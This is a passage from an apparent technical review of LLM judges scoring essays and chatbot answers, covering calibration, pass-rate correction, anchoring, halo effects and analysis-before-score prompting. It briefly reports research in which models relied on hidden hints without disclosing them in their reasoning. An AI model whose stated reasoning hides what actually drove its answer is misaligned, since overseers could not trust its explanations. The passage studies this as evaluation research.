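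Sunkavalli fitted each mapping on 100 essays, tested it on 400 others and repeated this with 200 random splits. The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), averaged over the judges. It also shows the results for Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, with a pass mark of 600.

| Correction | Error (points in 1,000) | Wrongly failed (% of all essays) | Wrongly passed (% of all essays) |
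|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56 | 1 |
| Constant offset | 160 | 10 | 16 |
| Linear mapping | 154 | 10 | 16 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 178 | 14 | 14 |

Fitting on very few essays achieved most of the gain. A constant offset fitted on 10 essays cut the error to 167, and one fitted on 30 cut it to 162. The linear mapping's six-point advantage over the offset could be due to chance.

Even the best correction left four-fifths of the error. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180 points. Without calibration, the typical judge had a larger error.

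The reason calibration can't do much better is that it changes how a judge uses the scale but not which essays it prefers. For a straight line, the smallest possible error is

standard deviation of human scores × √(1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between judge and human. The judges' correlations averaged 0.515, which gives 154 points, exactly what the linear mapping achieved. More calibration essays would hardly help. Some of the remaining error also belongs to the human scores, which no judge could predict perfectly.

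Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of equipercentile mapping to overfitting, meaning that it followed accidents of the 100 essays. But even with unlimited data, a mapping that gives the judge's scores the same average and spread as the human ones has an error of about

standard deviation of human scores × √(2 − 2*r*)

or 177 points here. The method's main handicap is probably that it restores the full human spread. When a judge wrongly places an essay near the top, stretching the scale moves that essay even further from its proper score. The line with the smallest error does the opposite. Its scores have only *r* times the human spread, or about half in this case, so they are still compressed.

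Corsi and colleagues found the same conflict. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks cut its average absolute error from 7.39 to 6.71 points, while stretching the original marks to match the human average and spread raised the error to 7.58. Yet weighted kappa rose from 0.39 without correction to 0.46 with the offset and 0.49 with stretching. Someone who wants the right number of Firsts in a year group may prefer the stretched marks, but the offset usually serves an individual student better.

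In that study, telling the models that LLM markers tend to compress marks and asking them to counteract this improved none of them and made Claude less accurate. Combining the three models didn't remove the compression either, because all three shared it. They erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

Adding information that the judge had neglected was more effective. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each grade should begin. Applying learned boundaries to the best single model lowered its weighted kappa from 0.58 to 0.54, because whole-number scores leave few places to put a boundary. Combining the average of the three best models with essay length raised kappa to 0.76, about the level of two human raters. The combined method gave a 5 or 6 to 71% of the essays that humans had scored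 that high, compared with 9% for the best model alone.

However, length alone reached 0.69, more than any of the 18 models without calibration. A formula that rewards length will reproduce these raters' scores, but students could exploit it by padding their essays. It also worked badly on one essay topic when Rangel and Davalos fitted it on the other six, and they advise against using length for decisions that matter to students.

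### Pass marks and changes of version

The constant offset reduced Nova Lite's wrong pass/fail decisions from 57% of all essays to 26%. Raising every score corrected most of the wrong fails, but it also passed many essays that should have failed. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make pass/fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

On the first set of English essays, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6 and the second rater's score as the reference, the uncalibrated judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%. The first rater, a trained person, wrongly failed 4%.

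Calibration works much better for averages over many students. When Sunkavalli calibrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 essays, the false 133-point drop between them shrank to an average of 0.1 points. A single calibration would usually leave a larger false change, but it would stay within about 13 points in 95% of cases.

A user can detect such a change without human scores by having both versions score the same essays and running a paired *t*-test on the differences. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version changes in Sunkavalli's study at least 86% of the time and gave a false positive about 5% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point change between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, required about 100 essays. The differences between two versions' scores had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. Even at 47, the average of 20 differences has a standard error of 10.5 points,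 which is too large to detect a 19-point change reliably.

Monitoring weighted kappa was less efficient and also requires human scores. It detected the large change between the two Sonnet versions 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% with 50.

### Correcting a pass rate

Pass/fail judges also compress differences between sets of answers. Let *q*₁ be the share of good answers that the judge passes and *q*₀ the share of bad answers that it fails. The earlier example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has *q*₀ = 0.7 and *q*₁ = 0.9. Its pass rate is 0.3 when every answer is bad and 0.9 when every answer is good, so when the share of good answers rises by 10 percentage points, the pass rate rises by only 6. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* points out, this judge overestimates the share of good answers when the true share is below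 75% and underestimates it when the true share is higher.

The formula from Jain and colleagues' study of agreeable judges also corrects this judge's pass rate. With *p* for the observed pass rate and *θ* for the true share of good answers, it becomes

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

If the judge passes 60% of the answers, the estimate is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

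The same approach works for scales with more than two grades. The two shares become a table showing how often the judge gives each grade to texts that deserve each grade, and inverting the table recovers the true distribution. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated 1,000 papers with six possible recommendations and a judge that favored the middle ones. The judge gave a "weak accept" to 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and the correction brought the estimate down to 265. The correction needs enough human-graded examples of every grade, which is difficult when top or bottom grades are rare. It corrects only the totals and doesn't identify which papers received the wrong grade.

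### When the pass-rate correction fails

As with the agreeable judges, the correction is unstable when the denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is small. The denominator is zero for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. The estimate can also fall outside the possible range. With the judge above, an observed pass rate of 25% would give an estimated accuracy of −8%.

An observed failure rate of zero is especially uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that recognizes only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in conversations with transaction agents. If such a judge flags nothing, the formula returns zero or less no matter how many failures it missed, so only a human check can reveal the true rate.

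The number of human labels also limits how precise the corrected estimate can be. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad answers to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ for the example judge. Even if the judge then grades an unlimited number of new answers, the 95% margin of error on the corrected estimate of 50% is about 9 percentage points. If people instead graded 200 of the new answers and the judge's grades were ignored, the margin would be about 7 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human grading alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

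*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recommends prediction-powered inference instead. In its basic form, this method applies the constant offset to pass rates. It measures how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the human one on a labeled sample, then subtracts the difference. The paper proves that this form has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. In the example, 200 labels would give a margin of about 6 points.

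Subtracting the offset works only if the labeled sample resembles the new answers. If half the labeled answers are good, the example judge's offset is +10 points. If 90% of the new answers are good, the judge will pass 84% of them, and subtracting 10 points gives 74%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 90%, because *q*₁ and *q*₀ don't depend on how many answers are good.

However, *q*₁ and *q*₀ may depend on whose answers the judge is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw pass rates put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' rates with one shared pair of *q*₁ and *q*₀ put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's correct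 answers from its wrong ones (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen), so the shared values were badly wrong for at least one model.

Estimating the values separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. A refined version of prediction-powered inference at least put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points instead of 5. Fiedler recommends measuring *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 for every model before trusting a corrected comparison, and claiming less when it is low or differs between models.

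### Does the choice of scale help?

Changing the scale might improve agreement between human and LLM scores without calibration. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, including tests of toxicity, moral judgment and summary quality. The researchers compared the average human score with the average LLM score using the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when two sets of scores differ in level or spread.

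| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Mean absolute error (% of range) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5 |

The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement overall, but its lead over 0–100 was small, and it came first on only four of the six benchmarks. The 0–10 scale was best on MT-Bench, which consists of open-ended questions, and 0–100 was best on a test of how similar two sentences are. Some of these differences may be chance, since each benchmark had only 25 items. The people also agreed with one another slightly less on the 0–10 scale, which may partly explain its poor result.

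Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the study compares ranges of numbers and doesn't show whether a judge does better with six whole-number grades than with a hundred.

Changing the scale can also invalidate an earlier calibration. Li and colleagues converted each LLM's scores on the three scales to a common range and checked whether they matched. They nearly matched on sentence similarity, where the average intraclass correlation was above 0.9. On MT-Bench the average was about 0.74, and for Mistral 7B it was only 0.48. Dividing a judge's 0–100 scores by 20 will not reliably give the scores it would have given out of 5, so a correction fitted on one scale needs refitting on the other.

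## How text written before a score affects it

A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, so a judge's score can depend on its written analysis only if the analysis comes before the score.

An analysis-first judge makes two random draws, first an analysis *A* and then a score *S*. Its overall chance of giving a particular score *s* is

P(*S* = *s*) = Σ P(*A*) × P(*S* = *s* | *A*)

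where the sum covers every analysis that the judge might write, and the last term is the chance of the score once the judge has written that analysis. A score-only judge draws the score directly.

With a score-first prompt, the reasons depend on the number. If a judge happens to write 8, it will go on to justify an 8, even if a 7 was more likely. As Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, note, such a rationale does not reflect the other scores that the judge might have given. A user who wants only the number can cut off the reply right after it and save the cost of the reasons, as Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, point out. (The request for reasons is still part of the prompt, so score-first and score-only prompts may give slightly different numbers.)

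Many recent models also reason in hidden text before they reply, so even when a prompt asks only for a score, the model analyzes first unless the user turns the hidden reasoning off. Lail and Markham (2026) turned it off in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*.

Like an analysis, a number in the prompt can affect the score that follows it. So can a judge's own earlier scores when it grades several dimensions in one reply.

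### An earlier score in the prompt

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges random earlier scores unrelated to the text. They prepared 20 tasks in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, each with one fairly good answer. Eight judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, and 4 was the minimum score for acceptance.

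The researchers used three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second also included a statement that the answer was a revision. The third added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score" drawn at random between 0 and 3.99, without revealing that the score was random. Each judge received each prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 calls.

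The table compares the version with the prior score to the plain one.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

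The 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. Claude's interval is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, because the effect varied a lot between tasks.

The prior score may not have caused all of this, since the attempt number and the notice of revision appeared with it. A judge might mark down an answer simply because it is a fourth attempt. Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest repeating the test with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

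The size of the prior score mattered in one closer test but not in another. On a creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the notice of revision and 4.36 with the prior score. The chance that its score began with a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%, but a prior score of 1.0 had nearly the same effect as one of 3.9. This looks more like a reaction to being told that the answer had failed before than a pull toward a particular number. But on a summarization task, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score.

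Lowering a score after learning of a low earlier one can be reasonable, because a real earlier score would be evidence about the text. But it defeats the purpose of asking for an independent second opinion. All the prior scores in the experiment were below the acceptance mark, so it didn't test whether a high one would inflate scores.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two prompt changes on that summarization task. One required GPT-4.1 to analyze each criterion separately before scoring, and the other told it to disregard the metadata (the prior score and the details around it).

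| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Analysis before scoring | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning to disregard metadata | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither change reduced the shift. The shift was larger with the analysis prompt, but only because the judge gave a higher score without the metadata under that prompt. With the metadata, its score was almost the same as under the ordinary prompt. This result comes from one task and one judge, and the judge may not always have written its analysis first, since the reply format listed the score before the rationale and the replies grew by only about 50 tokens.

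Earlier labels can mislead a judge in the same way as earlier scores. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 sorted 219 messaging campaigns into three classes. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label, its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. With the analysis prompt, accuracy started lower, at 68%, and fell to 63%. The warning prevented a drop here, and accuracy was 74% with or without the label.

Including a scored example in the prompt can also help. Lail and Markham had judges score four answers to each of 1,753 questions and counted how often the best answer got the highest score. For GPT-5.4, this happened 71.7% of the time. Adding a scored example raised the figure by one or two points, about as much as the margin of error. This measure depends only on the ranking, so it would not show whether the example raised or lowered scores overall.

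When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each answer, accuracy rose to 81.5% without the example, and including the example added almost nothing. They conclude that the example had mainly made the judge use the scale more consistently, which averaging already does.

### Several dimensions in one reply

In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score news summaries in one reply for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores.

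The researchers attribute this to the way a model generates text, with each score depending on the ones before it. But a high correlation doesn't prove that one score caused the other. Both scores might reflect the same overall assessment of the summary. Either process would produce a halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in human ratings in 1920.

Changing the order of the dimensions can separate the two explanations, because a general impression of the text should not depend on the order of the questions. When Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence within the list, the correlation between GPT-3.5's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 in first place, 0.391 in second, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in fourth. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports a larger test, in which six judges scored four dimensions of summaries and six of short stories, in varying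 orders. A dimension's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and dimension, though with this much data even a small effect can be significant.

Another test is to score each dimension in its own call, so that the judge never sees its other scores. Sunkavalli did this with the Portuguese essays. Good writers tend to do well on every dimension, so correlations between the scores would not have been enough to show that something else linked them. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the dimension. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar, and tends to do the same on argument, something outside the model must be affecting both scores. The residual halo is the average correlation between these prediction errors.

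Residual halo ranged from .15 to .49 among the twelve judges when they scored all five dimensions in one call. Six of the cheaper judges then scored 125 essays again with a separate call for each dimension. Residual halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from .31 to .16. The judges couldn't see their other scores in the separate calls, so the remaining .16 must have another source, such as a general impression of the essay that forms anew in each call. Sunkavalli added this exploratory test after the pre-registered study.

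Wang and colleagues describe a direct way to measure how an earlier score influences the next when a judge scores two answers in one reply. The method inserts each possible first score into the reply and checks how the second changes. They did not use it because its cost on a commercial service grows with the number of possible scores.

### Whether judges show more halo than people

Human raters also show halo, but Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that LLM judges show more. The judges' residual halo averaged .26 on the Portuguese essays. Trained human raters averaged .15 across two sets of English essays, with a value near zero on one set and .26 on the other. The difference between the two averages exceeded the pre-registered margin by only .016.

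That comparison used different essays, languages and rubrics for judges and people. Sunkavalli then made 7,700 more calls so that the judges could score the same English essays on the same dimensions as the raters. The result reversed:

| Essay set | LLM judges: range | LLM judges: median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Eighth | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

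No judge had more residual halo than the more halo-prone of the two raters on either set.

The human values in this table are much higher than in the first comparison, although the raters' scores are the same. The only change is that the statistical model now covers judges and people together. Residual halo therefore can't be compared between studies that calculate it differently. Sunkavalli also points out that the second comparison happened only after a reviewer questioned the first, and might not have happened if the first had favored the judges. There is no good evidence that judges show more halo than trained people, but the question remains open.

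These judges' correlations were also lower than GPT-4's near-perfect one from 2024. Before any adjustment for essay quality, their scores on different dimensions of the Portuguese essays had average correlations of .48 to .79, compared with .64 for the human scores. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem.

### What separate calls do and don't fix

If a teacher uses the five scores to tell students what to practice, the halo effect can hide a real weakness. Requesting each score in a separate call is a sensible precaution in that case, though it means sending the essay five times.

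Judgments with less halo effect are not necessarily better. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of chatbot replies in seven languages. The judges chose the better reply or declared a tie on each of five criteria, which were relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers measured agreement with human verdicts on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (first reply better, second reply better, or tie).

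Using a separate call for each criterion lowered agreement by 0.2 points on average when the judges gave only verdicts, and by 3.0 points when they had to write a rationale before each verdict. With rationales, every judge did worse in separate calls. The rationales were also about twice as long in separate calls. It is not clear why they did more harm there. The judges were choosing between two replies, which may differ from scoring one. Each judge answered only once, so the figures include some random variation.

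Grading each criterion in a separate call is also unlikely to correct an offset. Rao and Callison-Burch did this in their main runs, partly to avoid halo effects, but their LLM judges scored too low on as many panels as when the judges read the whole rubric at once.

### The argument for writing the analysis first

People often say that a judge will score more consistently if it writes its analysis first. The argument has three premises:

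1. The score depends on the analysis.
2. Once the judge has written a particular analysis, the score varies little.
3. The judge's analyses agree from run to run.

If all three premises are true, the scores should vary little overall. Each needs its own evidence, because a judge can satisfy one and fail another. For example, it might follow its analysis strictly but write a different analysis every time.

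The law of total variance makes this precise:

Var(*S*) = E[Var(*S* | *A*)] + Var(E[*S* | *A*])

or, in words,

total variance = average variance within an analysis + variance between analyses

One can measure the score variance within an analysis by keeping the analysis fixed and sampling the score many times. Measuring the variance between analyses requires having the judge write many analyses of the same text, averaging the scores that follow each one, and calculating the variance of those averages.

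Suppose a judge that writes only a score gives an essay a 6 in 25% of runs, a 7 in 50% and an 8 in 25%. The average score is 7 and the variance is 0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. The next table shows what could happen if the judge wrote an analysis first and each analysis fully determined the score that followed.

| Scores that the analyses lead to | Variance within an analysis | Variance between analyses | Total variance |
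|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (25%), 7 (50%), 9 (25%) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 (25%), 7 (50%), 8 (25%) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 (5%), 7 (90%), 8 (5%) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In all three rows, the analysis completely determines the score, so the first two premises are true. The rows differ only in how much the analyses agree with each other, yet the total variance is four times that of the score-only judge in the top row, the same in the middle row and a fifth as large in the bottom row.

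The middle row is a useful baseline because the analysis there removes no randomness and only moves it earlier in the reply. The choice between 6, 7 and 8 used to happen when the judge wrote the number. It now happens when the judge writes its praise and criticism, so the judge would look perfectly certain if only the final token were measured.

Most real analyses leave some doubt about the score. If the analyses in the middle row led to the expected score 80% of the time, one point higher 10% of the time, and one point lower 10% of the time, the variance within each analysis would be 0.2. This would bring the total variance to 0.7, which is more than without any analysis.

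The formula also has no term for the human reference, so it covers only how steady the scores are and not their offset.

### Whether the score depends on the analysis

A model writes the score after the analysis, so the score can depend on the analysis, but it doesn't have to. After reading an essay, a model may already be likely to give it an 8, and it may then write an analysis that suits an 8. The analysis and the score would match even though the analysis had no influence on the score.

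A judge's verdict usually matches its rationale. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to guess a judge's verdict from its rationale, without seeing the replies it had judged. When the verdict disagreed with the human label, these readers guessed the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human label from only 2%. The judges wrote the rationales before the verdicts, so the verdicts may have followed from the rationales. But the results would also fit if the judges leaned toward a verdict from the start and wrote rationales to support it.

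One way to test whether a judge's explanation affects its verdict is to change something that should not matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries of a document, one from an LLM and one from a traditional program that extracts sentences. Sometimes the summaries carried correct labels of their origin, sometimes swapped labels, and sometimes impressive but meaningless badges. The paper focuses on cases where swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged. If the explanation changes to suit the false labels in such a case, whatever changed in it can't have decided the verdict.

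Tapwal and colleagues report substantial rationalization of this kind. In their basic setup, the judge chose a summary and then explained its choice, so the finding applies more to score-first prompts than to analysis-first ones. They also cite earlier research in which models relied on hidden hints to answer questions but did not mention them in their step-by-step reasoning. That is a more direct warning about analysis-first prompts, because the models reasoned before answering.

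They also tested a stricter procedure. The judge first writes short notes on each criterion, with supporting quotes from the passages. It then scores from those notes alone and can't edit them. This made the judges much less sensitive to the labels. The procedure should make scores depend more on the analysis, but a judge that resists false labels may still give different scores when it evaluates the same text twice.

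A more direct test would replace a judge's analysis with one that reaches the opposite conclusion, then let the judge write the score. The score would change to match the new analysis if that judge's analysis affects its scores, and stay the same if not.

### How closely one analysis fixes the score

Wang and colleagues give the best evidence for the second premise. They had judges score chatbot answers from 1 to 9, either giving only the number or writing a short explanation first. They read the probabilities of all nine scores, rather than drawing one, and calculated the standard deviation. The table gives the average standard deviation as a fraction of the scale.

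| Judge | Set of answers | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | .103 | .039 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | .116 | .041 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | .101 | .060 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | .093 | .068 |

On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the explanation cut GPT-4o's typical spread from about 0.8 points to 0.3 points, a reduction in variance of roughly 85%. It also reduced Llama's spread, but by less. The change in the probabilities also supports the first premise, since the explanation must have influenced the score.

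However, the judge wrote only one explanation for each answer, using greedy decoding (as at temperature 0), so the figures with an explanation measure only the variance within a single analysis. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much other explanations of the same answer would have changed the score, so their results don't test the third premise. They interpret the narrower spread as a loss of information, because once the judge has written one line of reasoning, the spread no longer reflects the judge's initial uncertainty.

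### Why a narrower spread can lower accuracy

That initial uncertainty can be useful. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of giving one answer a 7 and a 40% chance of giving it an 8. It has a 60% chance of giving another answer a 7 and a 40% chance of giving it a 6. The answers tie on their most likely score, 7, but the first has a higher average score, 7.4 compared with 6.6. If each explanation led firmly to a 7, both averages would be 7 and that difference would disappear.

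Without explanations, the most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. The averages still identified the better answer in about 70% of those ties.

Wang and colleagues tested whether writing an explanation first helped four judges pick the answer that people preferred. GPT-4o and three small open models scored answers one at a time or in pairs on five datasets, giving 40 comparisons. When scores were calculated as the average of the judge's score distribution, the judges did better without an explanation in 30 of the 40. Llama's accuracy on single answers from RewardBench fell from 79.3% without an explanation to 72.7% with one, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 88.0% to 87.4%.

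The user of a black-box judge can't take this average. With the most likely score instead, the judges did better without an explanation in 26 of the 40 published comparisons, with two ties. The differences were usually smaller than with the average. GPT-4o did slightly better with an explanation when it scored single answers from RewardBench (85.1% against 84.0%).

Explanations helped more when the judge picked the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Prometheus 2, a small model trained for judging, picked the preferred MT-Bench answer 75.4% of the time with an explanation and only 33.4% without one. But it did better, at 81.6%, when it scored each answer separately and gave no explanation. Intermediate steps made GPT-4o less accurate when it ranked whole lists of answers. It ordered 86.8% of the MT-Bench pairs correctly when it wrote the ranking directly and 83.7% when it first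 compared the answers two at a time.

These results come from models released by 2024, and Wang and colleagues tried only one wording of each prompt, which asked for a short explanation. Their accuracy measure also covers only whether the judge picks the better answer, so it can't show whether scores are consistently too high or too low.

### Whether the analyses agree with one another

The third premise is the hardest to judge from a single reply, because any one analysis may look like the only reasonable reading of the text. There is some indirect evidence against it. Stureborg and colleagues averaged the scores from ten GPT-3.5 replies at various temperatures. Score-only prompts worked best at low temperatures, but analysis-first prompts improved as the temperature rose to about 0.5. After reading the replies, the researchers attributed this to more varied explanations. If all those explanations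 had led to the same score, averaging the ten scores would not have helped.

Temperature 0 makes the analyses more alike, but on a hosted service the rounding differences described earlier can still make them diverge.

On RewardBench, the spread of GPT-4o's scores was .103 of the scale without an explanation and .039 among scores that followed the same explanation. The total spread with explanations also includes differences between the average scores that follow different explanations. It would equal the spread without explanations if those averages had a standard deviation of √(.103² − .039²), or about .095 of the scale, which is three-quarters of a point on a scale from 1 to 9. If the averages for a typical answer varied by more than that, asking for explanations would make GPT-4o's scores less steady, even though scores that follow the same explanation vary less.

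## Whether analysis before scoring reduces variance between runs

Testing whether analysis reduces variance between runs requires repeating the whole call, so that the judge writes a new analysis each time. Two 2026 studies did this and compared the results with runs that gave only a score or verdict. All three judges in their main results were less consistent between runs when they wrote an analysis first. A 2025 study that seems to show the opposite mostly measured a different kind of consistency.

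### How noisy a single score is

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two answers to each of 29 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. They scored every answer 50 times at temperature 1. Differences between runs made up 44.7% of the variance in the scores, almost as much as differences between questions.

That share depends heavily on which texts the judge grades. The study's answers were good by design, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so they differed little in quality. The variance was 0.36 between runs and about 0.44 between questions. If the standard deviation between questions had been 2 points, the same variance between runs would have made up only 8% of the total. Sunkavalli's essays ranged from weak to strong, and differences between repeated calls made up a similar share, 7.8%.

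The same two judges also compared each pair of answers 50 times, picking the better one each time. The flip rate, the study's term for the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6% but varied widely. Nearly a third of the results had no flips, while 28% had a flip rate above 20%. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict came up in only 44% of the runs.

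The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. If a judge prefers one answer in 80% of runs and the other in 20%, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The published figures for each question imply that two runs of either judge would disagree on at least 18% of the questions.

Noise also varies with the scoring dimension. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times on each text. They measured the agreement between each model's runs with Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.8 is a common threshold for good agreement.

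| Judge | Is the summary factually consistent? | Which conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a distilled version) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

On a third task, the models scored news summaries from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, with a separate call for each. Scores from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 agreed well between runs on coherence and on consistency with the article. All three models had very low agreement between runs on fluency.

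The fluency result may be due as much to the summaries as to the judges. Alpha corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly every text gets the same score. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two raters who each use the first of two labels 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of the texts by chance, so actual agreement of 90% would count as worse than chance. If most of the summaries were fluent, a judge could give almost all of them the same score in every run and still have a low alpha.

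### The same judges with and without an analysis

*The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. Its main judges were two open models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B. They judged pairs of answers, one from each of two models, to 350 questions from MT-Bench and 150 harder ones from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions. The judges did three tasks: scoring each answer separately from 1 to 10, picking the better answer, and picking the better answer using a reference answer.

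Each task had two prompts. The direct prompt asked for only the score or verdict, while the reasoning prompt asked the judge to analyze the answers and write a brief explanation first. The researchers repeated every call ten times with different random seeds.

Consistency here is the share of neighboring pairs of runs that give the same verdict. Ten runs make nine such pairs (the first and second, the second and third, and so on), so a judge that changes its verdict three times in ten runs has a consistency of 6/9, or 0.67. The table gives the average consistency at temperature 1.

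| Judge | Task | MT-Bench: direct | MT-Bench: reasoning | MMLU-Pro: direct | MMLU-Pro: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Score each answer | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-Next | Pick the better one | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-Next | Pick, with a reference | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | Score each answer | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 | Pick the better one | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
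| Gemma 3 | Pick, with a reference | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The direct prompt was more consistent than the reasoning prompt in all twelve comparisons at temperature 1, and in all 24 at the other two temperatures in the main results, 0.01 and 3. On average, the reasoning prompt lowered consistency by 4.5 percentage points at temperature 0.01, 5.7 at temperature 1 and 13.2 at temperature 3. The 36 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same judges and questions, but nothing in the results suggests that the analysis made either judge more consistent.

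Some of the loss in consistency could come from replies that a program could not read. With the reasoning prompt at temperature 1, between 2% and 28% of Qwen3-Next's replies had no usable score or verdict, compared with at most 1% with the direct prompt. Unreadable replies can't explain all of the loss, because Gemma had almost none at that temperature and still became less consistent on every task.

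The two prompts for scoring single answers also differed in their criteria. The direct prompt asked only for a rating of quality, while the reasoning prompt listed six criteria, including depth and creativity, which gave the scores more ways to vary. The prompts for picking an answer with a reference were more alike, since both told the judge to compare the answers with the reference and look for mistakes. Gemma's consistency fell most on that task, so the extra criteria probably don't explain the result either.

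### Why a changing winner is not the same as a changing score

When the judges scored answers separately, Li and colleagues compared the two scores and recorded which answer won, so their consistency figures don't directly measure the variance of the scores.

A judge whose scores vary more can still be more consistent about which answer wins. For example, one imaginary judge gives the first answer a 7, 8 or 9 at random and always gives the second a 5. The first answer wins every time, so the judge's consistency is perfect. Another gives the first answer a 7 or an 8 with equal probability and always gives the second a 7. Its scores vary less, but its consistency is only about 0.5 because the result switches between a tie and a win for the first answer.

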